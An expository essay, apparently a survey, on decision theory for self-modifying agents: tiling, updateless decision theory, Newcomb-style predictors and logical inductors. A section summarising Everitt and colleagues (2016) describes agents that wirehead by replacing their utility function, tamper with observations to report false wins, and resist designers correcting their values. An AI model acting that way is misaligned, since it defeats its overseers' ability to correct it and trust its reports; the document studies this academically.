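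*Notes on can you control the past* distinguishes a whole agent from its decision algorithm, which may give a reason to expect closer agreement. The algorithm is much smaller than the agent and occurs in many more places, including the reasoning of a predictor who does not simulate the agent in full. If the same algorithm makes both the early and late decisions, they could have similar correlations even though the agent has learned a lot in between. But this does not answer the critic's example, because the human and the superintelligence may not share an algorithm.

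Demski defends the assumption modestly, treating results that depend on it as sanity checks that show a theory behaves well in easy cases. Where the assumption fails, he would count it as a success if UDT still chose its successor reasonably, though he would prefer a more general theory that tiled under weaker assumptions. In 2025, Demski and colleagues included a formal version of the assumption, Fine-Grained Fairness, among the premises of a tiling theorem for UDT.

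### Predictors that read source code

A predictor can read an agent's source code and still be fair. In Newcomb's problem, Omega uses the code only to predict what the agent will do. If a two-boxing program rewrites itself to take only the closed box before Omega examines it, Omega reads the new code, predicts that choice and fills the box. If Omega also foresees any later rewriting, it makes the same prediction whether the agent will simply take an action or modify itself so that it must take that action. In the Evil problem, such a predictor would foresee that the maximiser was about to turn into a program that takes the plain box, and would put the money in the shiny one, so the agent would gain nothing by the change.

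The fairness condition fails if Omega predicts what the maximiser would have done had it remained a maximiser. Omega might run an old copy of the code as if it still had to choose, or simulate the same standard maximiser for every visitor. The prediction then no longer applies to an agent that rewrites itself, though it still applies to one that merely copies a move.

A predictor can also use the code to identify the agent's decision theory and reward or punish the agent for that alone. drnickbone describes an Omega that leaves the closed box empty for any agent running TDT, however many boxes it takes. This problem is not even action-determined. An environment can instead reward the *behaviour* that a theory recommends. In the Lizard World of Demski's 2024 post, the inhabitants reward agents for following the policy that a rival of UDT would recommend. A UDT agent that thinks it might end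 up there can follow that policy and earn the reward without giving up UDT.

Even a predictor that doesn't reward or punish agents for their decision theory can create a motive to self-modify if some programs are easier to predict than others. Suppose that, in Newcomb's problem, Omega predicts a one-line program with certainty but is right about a complicated maximiser only 60% of the time. If both take one box, the one-line program gets $1,000,000 and the maximiser expects $600,000. The maximiser can make the same choice as the program, but it would have to change its own code to become as simple.

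## Trusting a future choice before knowing what it will be

A maximiser can compute a rival program's next move but not its own. To compare staying a maximiser with becoming the rival, it must therefore assign a value to its own next choice before it knows which action it will choose.

### The Vingean principle

The *Vingean principle*, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, requires that trust in a successor not depend on predicting its exact actions. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue. The programmers did not know which moves it would make against Kasparov, but they ran it because they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe it would be trying to win. A chess player who wonders whether to think for another minute is in a similar position. She can't know what she will think, but she expects the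 thinking to help her win, and she would move at once if she expected it to be aimed at losing.

In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares treat this as a safety problem. They want an agent's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent than it is. An agent that had to know every move in advance could never trust such a successor, because it could not work out all the moves itself. In the theory of tiling agents, the principle becomes a rule about what an agent may rely on. The agent may reason that *every* action its successor takes will meet some standard, but not that the successor will take a particular action.

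The commuter applies the principle when she leaves home thinking, "I'll cross the river whichever way looks best to me when I get there." This can reassure her only if the way that looks best at the river also tends to be good by her present standards.

### Matching pennies against a perfect predictor

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Suppose an agent gets 1 if the sides differ and 0 if they match, and its opponent is a perfect predictor who always shows the side that the agent is about to show. The agent gets 0 in every round.

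*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* uses this game to show how causal decision theory can violate the assumption that abstract and concrete expected utility are equal. As in the Evil problem, the causal agent plugs each action into the environment while holding the prediction fixed, and it ends up mixing its actions in a way that it can't predict. If it shows heads with probability p, so does the predictor, and the agent values its actions as follows:

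- heads: 1 − p
- tails: p

These are equal at p = 0.5, so each side of the coin looks worth 0.5. The agent also knows that it has lost every round, so it values "I take an action" at 0.

An agent that conditions on its action instead supposes that it shows heads, infers that the predictor does too, and expects 0.

| Agent | Heads | Tails | "I take an action" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugs actions into the environment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
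| Conditions on its action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that, before the game, the agent that plugs in actions can turn itself into a program that always shows heads. By its own method, it values the program's play at 0.5 and its own later choice at 0, so it prefers to change. The agent could easily copy the program, and during the game it would also value showing heads at 0.5. But it already knows that this later estimate will be wrong whenever it acts on it. The ability to copy therefore gives an agent no reason to stay as it is unless it also expects its later choice to be worth what it will seem to be worth at the time.

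The agent that conditions on its action loses just as often but has no such conflict, because the assumption requires only that the values agree, and they may both be 0. One reader of Appel's post suggested that an ideal Bayesian reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards how to act, would also avoid the conflict, as long as the fear of irreversible mistakes did not distort its learning. It would come to believe that its own action causes the predictor's response, much as it would learn to take one box if it faced Newcomb's problem repeatedly.

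### How a trader would profit from the gap

Appel expects a logical inductor to value the two descriptions equally because traders would exploit any difference. But a logical inductor sets prices for statements, and a utility is a quantity. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expectation of a quantity X between 0 and 1 on day n as the average price of the n statements "X is greater than 0", "X is greater than 1/n", up to "X is greater than (n − 1)/n". If the four prices on day 4 are $1.00, $0.90, $0.60 and $0.30, the expectation is 0.70. A trader that buys a quarter of a share in each of the four statements has in effect bought one share in X, and the approximation gets finer each day.

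Suppose an agent is about to take the ferry. It prices the utility of "I take whatever I choose" at 0.40 and the utility of "I take the ferry", conditional on taking it, at 0.55. A trader buys a share in the first for 40 cents and sells a conditional share in the second for 55 cents. Once the agent has taken the ferry, the two descriptions provably refer to the same sequence of actions, so any gain on one share cancels the loss on the other, and the trader keeps the 15-cent difference. The trader can do this without learning the utility, which matters because the utility may depend on an infinite future.

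If the agent takes the bridge instead, the conditional sale is void, and the trader is left with a share it bought only to offset that sale. The trade therefore works only for the action the agent will actually take, which is all the assumption requires.

The definition of a logical inductor supports the assumption only in the limit, because it allows traders to make money as long as they can't make unlimited profits at limited risk. It therefore allows a gap of 15 cents on one turn, or similar gaps on a thousand turns. If gaps of at least a cent kept returning forever and a trader could recognise them efficiently, its profits would grow without limit, so such gaps must eventually stop, but the definition doesn't determine when. Appel's proof needs exact equality at the turn in question, because where staying and switching tie, even a tiny error could make the agent rewrite itself.

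### Trusting later estimates

For any supposition φ, the general form of conditional future-trust is

E₁[E₂[U] given φ] = E₁[U given φ].

In the proof, φ is "I take x at turn 1".

Without the supposition, this is a familiar principle of probability. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet was the murderer should already be convinced. In less extreme cases, her current probability should be the average of her possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. If the commuter thinks the morning bulletin is equally likely to raise her probability of finding a ferry to 0.6 or lower it to 0, that probability should now be 0.3. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for logical inductors, which update their probabilities by calculating as well as by observing. In the limit, an inductor's expectation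 of a quantity equals what it now expects its expectation to be on a later day. Agents that reason by proof have trouble trusting their own later proofs in a comparable way because of the Löbian obstacle.

Another of their theorems is closer to what Appel needs. Let w be a weight between 0 and 1 that the inductor's prices will have determined by the later day. Then, in the limit,

E_now[X · w] ≈ E_now[E_later[X] · w].

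Suppose X is the value of a bundle of goods, and w is 1 if the inductor will later value the bundle above 70 cents and 0 otherwise. Dividing both sides by the expected weight gives, roughly,

E_now[X given E_later[X] > 0.7] ≈ E_now[E_later[X] given E_later[X] > 0.7].

This is conditional future-trust for one supposition, "I will later value the bundle above 70 cents". It does not automatically extend to "I take x". The weight has to vary continuously with the prices, so even the cut-off at 70 cents must be slightly blurred. A maximiser's choice, however, can switch from x to another action after an arbitrarily small change in price. Dividing by the expected weight can also magnify errors. If the two sides of the weighted equation differ by 0.001 and the expected weight is 0.01, the conditional expectations differ by 0.1.

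The blurring matters for sentences such as "Tomorrow I will give this sentence a probability below 0.5." If tomorrow's probability is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so an inductor that supposes this today should give the sentence a probability of 0 and disagree with its later self. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it does. Once the inductor has learned how such sentences work, its probability on the day in question settles so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. If the inductor supposes only that its later probability will be *extremely close* to 0.5, it gives the sentence about 0.5 today as well. It can therefore trust its later beliefs in general and still recognise a paradox that its later self will get wrong, which an agent that trusted its later estimates under every supposition could not do.

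### Suppositions that remain unsettled

A commenter on Appel's post objected to conditional future-trust on different grounds. The commenter thought that even restricting it to suppositions the agent is certain to settle asks too much of a logical inductor. If φ is true but undecidable, meaning the inductor's axioms neither prove nor refute it, the inductor never becomes certain of φ, even in the limit.

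The commuter can run into the same difficulty without any undecidable sentences. Suppose the ferry has a 50% chance of a hidden engine fault, which would make the trip worth 0 instead of 12. If she supposes at home that there is a fault, she values the ferry trip at 0. But she can't see the engine from the landing, so she will value the trip at 6 there whether or not there is a fault. The left-hand side of the equation is therefore 6 and the right-hand side is 0. If the operator put up a notice about faults at the landing, both sides would be 0.

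Appel answered that the claim was not meant to cover all sentences, and that the proof needs it only for statements about the agent's own previous action. The commenter pointed out that finding out eventually was not enough, and Appel agreed that the agent must find out by the next turn.

The commenter had also suggested an alternative that puts the supposition inside the later estimate:

E₁[E₂[U given φ]] = E₁[U given φ].

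The commuter satisfies this even without the notice, because at the landing she can still work out that the trip would be worth 0 if there were a fault. Appel replied that the proof would not work with the alternative, because it assumes φ. The proof compares the maximiser with its rival at turn 2 on the assumption that the agent has taken x and knows it. The alternative also averages over cases in which the agent took some other action and only imagines having taken x, and the proof establishes nothing about the agent's later estimates in those cases.

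The restriction answers the objection about undecidable sentences. The restricted equation follows from the ordinary laws of probability for a reasoner that obeys them, learns only by observation and forgets nothing. It is less clear whether a logical inductor satisfies the equation, even in the limit. Appel's post calls this "extremely plausible" but not certain. Appel later lost confidence in conditional future-trust "for all conditionals", but did not explain why in the discussion. The proof needs it only for suppositions about the agent's own last action, and it is unclear whether Appel's doubt extends to those.

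Forgetting is a separate reason to distrust a future choice. If the commuter has read that today's ferry is unsafe but knows she will have forgotten this by the time she reaches the river, she can predict that her later estimate of the ferry will be too high. Being certain about her last move does not help, because she will have lost different information. She has reason to write herself a note or, failing that, to let the neighbour decide. Appel concedes that future-trust probably fails when the later agent discards information, and that the proof does not really solve the problem.

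### What the later self aims at

A commuter who expects to be too optimistic about the ferry has reason to let the neighbour decide. She could also have reason to do so if her later estimates were perfectly accurate but she knew that at the river she would care more about the view than about getting to work. Appel's assumptions rule this out, because they use the same utility function U at both turns and the later maximiser maximises it. But an agent that can rewrite itself could also rewrite U.

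*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would want to modify itself. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world together with its policy or utility function for the next step. It can make any modification at any time, which deliberately overestimates what a real agent could do. It receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later steps by a factor γ below 1, which excludes cases like the button that an agent should press as late as possible. The paper also assumes that the agent's observations do not depend on its modifications, a kind of fairness condition.

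Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. What it does next depends on how it calculates the value of the future, and they distinguish three kinds of value function. A *hedonistic* value function scores each future step by the utility function the agent will have at that step. An *ignorant* one uses the current utility function but assumes that the current policy will keep choosing the moves even if the agent modifies itself. A *realistic* one uses the current utility function and takes into account that the modified agent will choose the moves.

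For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 per step if it continues to play properly, and 0.1 if it no longer cares about chess. A constant reward of r per step is then worth r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r, in total.

| Value function | Leave the utility function alone | Replace it with "always 1" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Makes the replacement |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent, so may make it by accident |
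| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Declines |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, always switching to the constant utility function is optimal, because no policy could achieve a higher value. An ignorant agent values all modifications equally, so it could just as well damage its own circuits. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will change only to policies that also choose optimally by its original utility function in every situation it actually reaches. A later policy may still contain bad responses to situations that never arise. The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened, since this changes the agent's observations but not its utility function.

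The realistic agent is therefore the one with no reason to modify itself harmfully, but it may still stop being a maximiser. It could replace itself with a faster program that makes equally good moves, and Everitt and colleagues count this freedom as an advantage. They also let the agent break ties in any way, whereas Appel has to break them in favour of the maximiser. The difference seems to come from what the agents know. The realistic agent has already worked out the best response to everything it might observe, so a policy that ties for best today will still be among the best tomorrow. Appel's maximiser revises its estimates as it calculates, so a program that ties today may look worse at the next turn, when it is too late to keep the choice open. In this sense Everitt and colleagues assume much of the trust in later estimates that Appel tries to justify, which lets them isolate the question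 of aims.

The realistic agent's commitment to its original utility function is desirable only if that function was right. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in the function. If the designers intend the agent to learn its values by changing its utility function with experience, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. This is because any later version with different values is a worse successor by its current utility function.

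## Copying and self-modification in updateless agents

An agent can refuse to copy a better policy even if its beliefs are accurate, it has forgotten nothing and its values haven't changed. The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In the version that Demski and colleagues use, Omega, who predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so. The agent knows these rules. Before the toss, a policy of paying is therefore worth

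0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this must choose between losing $10 and losing nothing, so it refuses to pay under both causal and evidential decision theory. The paying policy is *transparent*, meaning the agent can compute the policy's next move before it has to act. It could easily copy the move, but it prefers to keep the $10. The evening before, the agent can foresee this refusal, so it would give up to $45 for a device that forces it to pay. In Newcomb's problem, only the causal decision theorist had a motive to bind itself like this, but here the evidential decision theorist has one too.

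Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $10 and brings nothing in return, so the refusal is not a mistake in the way that the commuter's being too optimistic about the ferry would be. The agent's judgment changes because before the toss it counts the $100 it might win on tails, and afterwards it knows it hasn't won it. Nesov points out that an agent with advance warning could sign a contract that penalised it for not paying. In his version, however, the agent first hears of the game after the toss, so only its way of deciding can make it pay.

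Philosophers disagree about whether losses of this type count against a decision theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) discussed other cases, in which standard decision theory leads agents who cannot bind themselves through a series of choices to disaster. They argued that this does not count against the theory if it leads only such agents to disaster. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, finds that their claim has surprising implications for other debates and suggests rejecting it. The dispute matters less for tiling, because both sides can accept that an updating agent that can bind itself before the toss will want to do so.

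### Deciding by the prior

Updateless decision theory (UDT) removes the conflict by making the later choice with the earlier estimates. Its original form, which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), now goes by the name UDT 1.0. For an observation o and an action a, let E[u given o → a] be the utility that the agent expects if its response to o is a. The expectation uses the agent's *prior*, meaning its beliefs before it observed anything. After observing o, UDT 1.0 takes the available action with the highest value of

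E[u given o → a].

In the mugging, E[u given heads → pay] is $45 and E[u given heads → refuse] is $0. These values stay the same when the agent sees that the coin has landed heads, so it pays. The evening before, it can foresee that it will pay, so a device that forces it to pay would be worth nothing.

An agent that never updates can still respond to evidence. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and it gets a higher score for more accurate probabilities. The answer it gives after two red balls affects its score only in cases where the first two balls are red, so it can ignore all other cases when choosing that answer. In those cases, three of the eight remaining balls are red, so its best answer is 3/8, the same answer an updating agent would give.

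UDT therefore departs from updating only when the agent's response to one observation affects cases in which it observes something else. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with another version of the mugging. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start, and the agent watches some demonstration tosses before the real one. If, on tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same demonstrations, the agent should use them to estimate the probability h of heads. Paying is then worth −$10 × h + $100 × (1 − h), so the agent should pay if h is below 10/11. If Omega instead considers everything the agent might have seen, and gives it the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall probability of paying, the agent should pay whatever it saw. In both versions, the agent should update on the demonstrations exactly when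 Omega conditions its prediction on them.

The answer also depends on which predictors the agent expected to meet. In the discussion of Nesov's post, one participant imagined No-mega, a being who rewards people who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega, who would pay a refuser $100, and 1 − p to meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $45 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth $100 × p. Refusing is better if p is above 9/29, or about 31%, and a UDT agent with such a prior will refuse even if it is facing Omega. Its earlier self again has no reason to bind it, because the later self makes the same calculation with the same numbers.

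### Effective policies

A self-modifying action forces particular policy-points into the agent's policy. Demski and colleagues assume that for every such action there is another that looks the same from the outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For instance, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so.

With these twins, one can remove a self-modifying action from a policy without changing how the agent behaves. One replaces the action with its twin and, at each observation where the action would have forced a response, writes that response into the policy. The rest of the policy stays the same. Repeating this until no self-modifying actions are left gives the *effective policy*, eff(π), of the original policy π.

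If an updating agent installs the device the evening before the mugging, the device overrides the agent's refusal to pay.

| | Evening before | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | Install the device | Refuse |
| Effective policy | Pretend to install the device | Pay |

An outside observer would see the same behaviour in both cases. The paper assumes that modifications always work and that every policy has exactly one effective policy. The second assumption rules out both endless loops of self-modification and conflicts in which the result depends on which action one removes first.

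These definitions have copying built in. Unlike Appel's maximiser, the agent does not have to run rival programs to find out their moves. Any response that a modification can force is already among the actions available to the unmodified agent, and its list of possible policies includes the effective policy. The formalism therefore cannot represent a modification that would let the agent find moves it could not have found before, such as an upgrade to a stronger chess program. The definitions also leave open whether the agent will want to make the moves that a modification would force on it.

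### Choosing a whole policy at once

UDT 1.1, which Dai proposed in 2010, chooses once from all possible policies. It picks the policy π with the highest E[u given π], again calculated using its prior, and then responds to every observation as π prescribes.

To show that UDT 1.1 tiles, Demski and colleagues assume *Policy Fairness*, the assumption that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. An environment may then reward or punish anything the agent does or would do, but may not distinguish installing the device from pretending to install it and paying anyway. Policy Fairness covers cases that Appel's proof leaves out, because utility in that proof depends only on the actions that programs actually take. In the mugging, agents that would pay and agents that would refuse do the same thing on tails, yet only those that would pay get $100. Policy Fairness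 allows this because the two kinds of agent have different effective policies.

The paper's Theorem 1 states that, under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. To prove it, take any self-modifying policy π. Its effective policy contains no self-modifications, so removing them again changes nothing, and eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). This means that π and eff(π) have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness,

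E[u given π] = E[u given eff(π)].

For every policy that modifies the agent, there is thus an equally good one that does not, which proves the theorem.

Demski and colleagues do not find this result very satisfying, because the agent at one moment never has to trust itself at another. A commuter who followed UDT 1.1 would decide before leaving home what to do for every combination of sky, wind forecast and ferry. At the river she would only look up the answer. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, notes that an agent that remembers its best policy needs no further expected-utility calculations. The theorem does not meet the Vingean principle, because the earlier self has already made the later choice.

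Such an agent could also be built only for the smallest problems. Suppose it makes ten choices, each between two actions, and sees one of two observations between consecutive choices. It can face 1,023 different situations, so it has to compare 2¹⁰²³, or about 10³⁰⁸, policies. In a later post, *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, Appel calls the calculation "ludicrously hard" and shows that the running time grows double-exponentially with the number of steps.

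### The red and green buttons

UDT 1.0 avoids this calculation by considering only its response to the current observation, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that must press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and has it choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules on both turns.

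Suppose that on either turn the agent gives probability q to pressing red on the other turn, whatever it presses now. It values the buttons as follows:

- red: $5 × q
- green: $10 × (1 − q)

Red looks better if q is above 2/3. For example, if q is 0.9, red is worth $4.50 and green is worth $1. The agent then presses red both times and gets $5, half of what it could have had. If it could not tell the two turns apart, they would count as one observation with one response, and UDT 1.0 would press green both times.

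Appel compares the agent's choices in different situations to the moves of separate players who all want the same thing. If every player expects the others to press red, none can gain by pressing green alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it can persist even though everyone would prefer a different one. UDT 1.1 avoids this problem because it compares the four combinations of buttons as wholes.

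The policy of always pressing green is fully transparent, and the agent can make the moves it prescribes. But copying the policy on one turn is only worthwhile if the agent also copies it on the other, and it doesn't expect to. The updating agent in the mugging had a different reason for not copying: it used different estimates at its two moments. Here, the agent uses the same prior on both turns, but on each turn it treats its choice on the other as outside its control.

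Self-modification can give the agent control over its later action. Suppose that on its first turn the agent can press green and also force itself to press green on its second. It values this option at $10 and the best move without self-modification at $4.50, so it modifies itself. A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 must exclude such problems.

The simplest way to do so is to assume *Policy Coordination*. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of its responses, considered separately, also looks at least as good as the agent's actual response to the same observation. The buttons example violates this assumption because always pressing green is better than always pressing red, but a single green press looks worse than a single red one.

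According to Theorem 2, a UDT 1.0 agent that satisfies both assumptions never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose it did at some observation o. The agent's actual policy, π\*, would then contain a self-modifying response to o. By Policy Fairness, eff(π\*) is exactly as good as π\*, so by Policy Coordination, the response of eff(π\*) to o must look at least as good as that of π\*. But the response of eff(π\*) is not self-modifying, so the agent cannot have strictly preferred a self-modifying one.

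Demski and colleagues criticise their own theorem for assuming most of what it should explain. The agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its decisions are good, not because of anything it knows about how it makes them.

### Reasoning about one's own decision procedure

Theorem 3 establishes the same conclusion for UDT 1.0 from five assumptions under which the agent reasons about its later choice. Suppose that when the agent observes o, it can take a self-modifying action m, which forces it to respond to another observation o′ with f. In the mugging, o is the evening before, m is installing the device, o′ is heads and f is paying.

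*Limited Self-Modification* requires every self-modifying action to force exactly one response, to a different observation. The forced response cannot itself be self-modifying, so modifications cannot form chains.

*Fine-Grained Fairness* replaces Policy Fairness. If m̂ is the outwardly identical twin of m, then

E[u given o → m] = E[u given o → m̂ and o′ → f].

Installing the device must be worth exactly as much as pretending to install it while being an agent that pays anyway. This formalizes Demski's earlier idea that a self-modification should have the same correlations as the later action it forces.

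*Knowledge of Decision Procedure* requires the agent to be certain that it responds to each observation with whatever action UDT 1.0 ranks highest. The agent doesn't have to know which action that is.

The remaining assumptions concern two ways of choosing a response to o′. The *solo choice* is the best response to o′ when those responses are ranked on their own, as in UDT 1.0. The *joint choice* is the response to o′ in the best pair of responses to o and o′, among pairs whose response to o leaves the agent unmodified. *Action Coordination* requires the agent to be certain that these two choices are the same action.

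*Faith in Joint Argmax* concerns the difference between describing an action and naming it. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.) The agent can suppose that its response to o′ is "the joint choice, whatever that is", and then estimate how well it can do by choosing its response to o. This estimate must be at least as high as the value of the best pair of named actions.

The proof starts with the value of self-modification and ends with the value of the best action that leaves the agent unchanged. The last two columns give the values for the mugging and for the buttons with q = 0.9.

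| What the agent supposes | Compared with the line above | Reason | Mugging | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It takes m at o | | | $45 | $10 |
| It takes m̂ at o and f at o′ | Equal | Fine-Grained Fairness | $45 | $10 |
| It takes the best unmodified action at o, and f at o′ | Equal or higher | m̂ is one of the unmodified actions | $45 | $10 |
| It takes the best pair of actions at o and o′ | Equal or higher | f is one of the actions at o′ | $45 | $10 |
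| It takes the best unmodified action at o, and the joint choice at o′ | Equal or higher | Faith in Joint Argmax | $45 | $10 |
| It takes the best unmodified action at o, and the solo choice at o′ | Equal | Action Coordination | $45 | $4.50 |
| It takes the best unmodified action at o | Equal | Knowledge of Decision Procedure | $45 | $4.50 |

If all the assumptions hold, the last line is at least as high as the first, so the agent does not strictly prefer m. The last step works because the agent already knows that it will make the solo choice at o′, so supposing this tells it nothing new. (Demski and colleagues use different names in the proof itself, where Faith in Joint Argmax appears as "Generalized Faith in Argmax" and Action Coordination as "Weak Action Coordination".)

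In the mugging, the joint choice on heads is to pay. The solo choice is also to pay, because UDT 1.0 ranks responses by their value before the toss, so the device adds nothing. This conclusion would not hold for an updating agent. It knows that on heads it will do what looks best *after* updating, which is to refuse, so not installing the device is worth $0 to it.

In the button problem, the chain fails one step earlier. The best pair is green and green, so the joint choice for the second turn is green. But the agent is 90% sure that its solo choice will be red, whereas Action Coordination requires it to be certain that the solo choice matches the joint one. Replacing the joint choice with the solo choice reduces the value from $10 to $4.50, so the agent gains $5.50 by modifying itself. The other four assumptions hold, so the agent has a reason to modify itself only because Action Coordination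 fails.

A UDT agent that expects to press green faces the same buttons and payoffs, but its solo and joint choices agree, so it has no motive to modify itself. The agent's prior, as well as the environment, can therefore affect whether UDT 1.0 tiles.

This proof does not need Appel's assumption of conditional future-trust, because UDT 1.0 uses the same prior for every choice and has no revised estimates to trust. The proof does need Action Coordination, because UDT 1.0 makes these choices one by one.

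### What one forced response leaves out

Limited Self-Modification makes the theorem much narrower than Appel's result. Appel's agent considers handing over its entire future to another program, but the agent in Theorem 3 can fix only one later response. The commuter could put her alarm clock out of reach, for example, but she could not permanently give her neighbour her key and pass.

A third button shows that the restriction matters, because coordination between every two responses does not guarantee coordination among three. Suppose the agent gets $10 for pressing green on all three turns, $5 for pressing red on all three, and nothing otherwise, and that it is practically certain of pressing red on the other two turns. For any two turns, the best pair is red and red, because the remaining press will almost certainly be red as well. The solo and joint choices therefore agree, at least very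 nearly, and forcing green on one other turn would gain nothing. But if the agent could press green and force green on both other turns, it would value this at $10 instead of $5.

Demski and colleagues call the restriction severe and expect others could weaken it considerably. They think some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent that changes itself permanently never observes all the consequences, and so cannot find out whether the change was good.

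They also present an earlier version of the proof, Theorem 4, which has a stronger coordination assumption. It requires the agent to be certain that learning its response to one observation would never change which response to another is best. The button problem violates this assumption whatever the agent expects to do, since green is the best answer to green and red is the best answer to red. Theorem 4 therefore does not apply even to an agent that is confident of pressing green, while Theorem 3 can. However, Theorem 4 has a slightly more specific conclusion, that a self-modifying action is never better than its own twin.

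### Knowing how good the next move will be

Demski and colleagues are most troubled by the assumption of Faith in Joint Argmax. They compare it to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is. The agent doesn't have to predict its action, so the theorem formally satisfies the Vingean principle. But the agent has to value the unknown action as highly as if it had already identified it, which they consider almost a violation of the principle.

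Suppose a chess player thinks that sacrificing her rook would give her an 80% chance of winning and that her only other reasonable move would give her 50%. She hasn't finished her analysis, and she is 90% sure that it will end with her choosing the sacrifice. If her choice tells her nothing more about the position, she values "the move I judge best, whatever it is" at

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77.

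Faith in Joint Argmax would require this to be at least 0.80. As it is, she would accept an offer to force her to make the sacrifice, because that would remove the 10% chance of her choosing the other move. With unlimited time to think, she would compare the two numbers and be sure of her choice. An agent with limited computing power can easily be in her position, because its later choice depends on a calculation it hasn't finished. *Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026), which tries to avoid assuming unlimited computing power, lets the agent fall slightly short of the required value.

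The assumption sets only a lower limit. If the player valued her unknown move at 95%, she would satisfy the assumption and turn down the offer to force the sacrifice, even though her confidence was misplaced. An agent can therefore meet all the conditions of Theorem 3 because it overestimates itself. The theorem shows that such an agent would not want to modify itself, but not that this decision would be right.

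The assumptions also require the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which can lead to paradoxes of self-reference. Paul Christiano and others have proposed a way to assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities without contradiction. Demski and colleagues think using it would improve the theorem but not make it realistic, because no feasible computer could do the calculations.

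### A prior worth keeping

UDT makes every choice using its prior, so it does not have to trust its later estimates, but it depends heavily on the prior being reasonable. This is a serious problem for an agent that has to compute its beliefs. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, because it has had very little time to compute. A UDT agent that used those prices forever would be bound by what Demski and colleagues call "basically arbitrary" judgements.

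The paper's goal is for the agent to treat the results of its own calculations as it treats the demonstration tosses in the biased mugging. It would act as if it had updated on them unless it had a good reason not to, such as a predictor that did not take them into account. Defining such an agent requires first deciding what counts as an observation. An agent's beliefs can change through further thought even if it sees nothing new, so the paper suggests using the agent's full list of beliefs as the observation. But at any given time, a logical inductor has probabilities for only a finite number of statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any statement the inductor had assessed. The inductor would therefore have no probability for the observations that UDT has to consider.

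Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical inductor that does assign probabilities to these long statements. It treats each day's change in beliefs as an ordinary update on learning the new beliefs, so today's probability for any statement is the average of the probabilities it might have tomorrow. The modified inductor can still be unreasonable. For example, it may be certain that its beliefs will not change, and then treat every change as an event with probability zero. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further conditions would allow UDT 1.0 to work with such an inductor and lead to a more realistic tiling theorem. An earlier attempt by Martín Soto and Demski to define UDT for logical inductors did not produce such a theorem.

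## When the other policy is opaque

Appel's proof and the theorems of Demski and colleagues assume that the agent can make the same moves as any policy it might adopt. To do this, the agent must have those moves available and know which one the policy would make. A policy is *opaque* if the agent cannot compute the policy's next move before the agent has to act, whatever else it knows about the policy. An opaque policy can give a maximiser a reason to rewrite itself, even in a fair environment and even if it trusts its later judgement completely.

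### The hamster dance

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* illustrates this with an environment that rewards an agent for doing the hamster dance. The agent is fairly sure it remembers the steps, but another program would make it perform them correctly. Appel gives no figures for the example, but simple ones show how large the incentive can be.

Suppose the next step is either left or right, and a correct step is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The rival program steps correctly with probability 0.95, whichever way it goes, and the agent thinks it will go left with probability 0.6. Left is the correct step if the rival would correctly go left or mistakenly go right, so the agent values stepping left at

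0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59.

Stepping right is worth 0.41, while becoming the rival is worth 0.95. The agent gains 0.36 by rewriting itself. A left step earns the same whoever takes it, so the environment does not penalise the agent for being a maximiser.

If the agent can compute that the rival will go left, its estimate for stepping left rises to 0.95. It can then copy the step, so it no longer has an incentive to become the rival. A partial clue removes part of the incentive. If the agent's best guess about the rival's step has probability r of being right, making that step is worth 0.05 + 0.9r, and becoming the rival instead adds 0.9 × (1 − r).

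| Probability of the agent's best guess | Value of making that step | Gain from becoming the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

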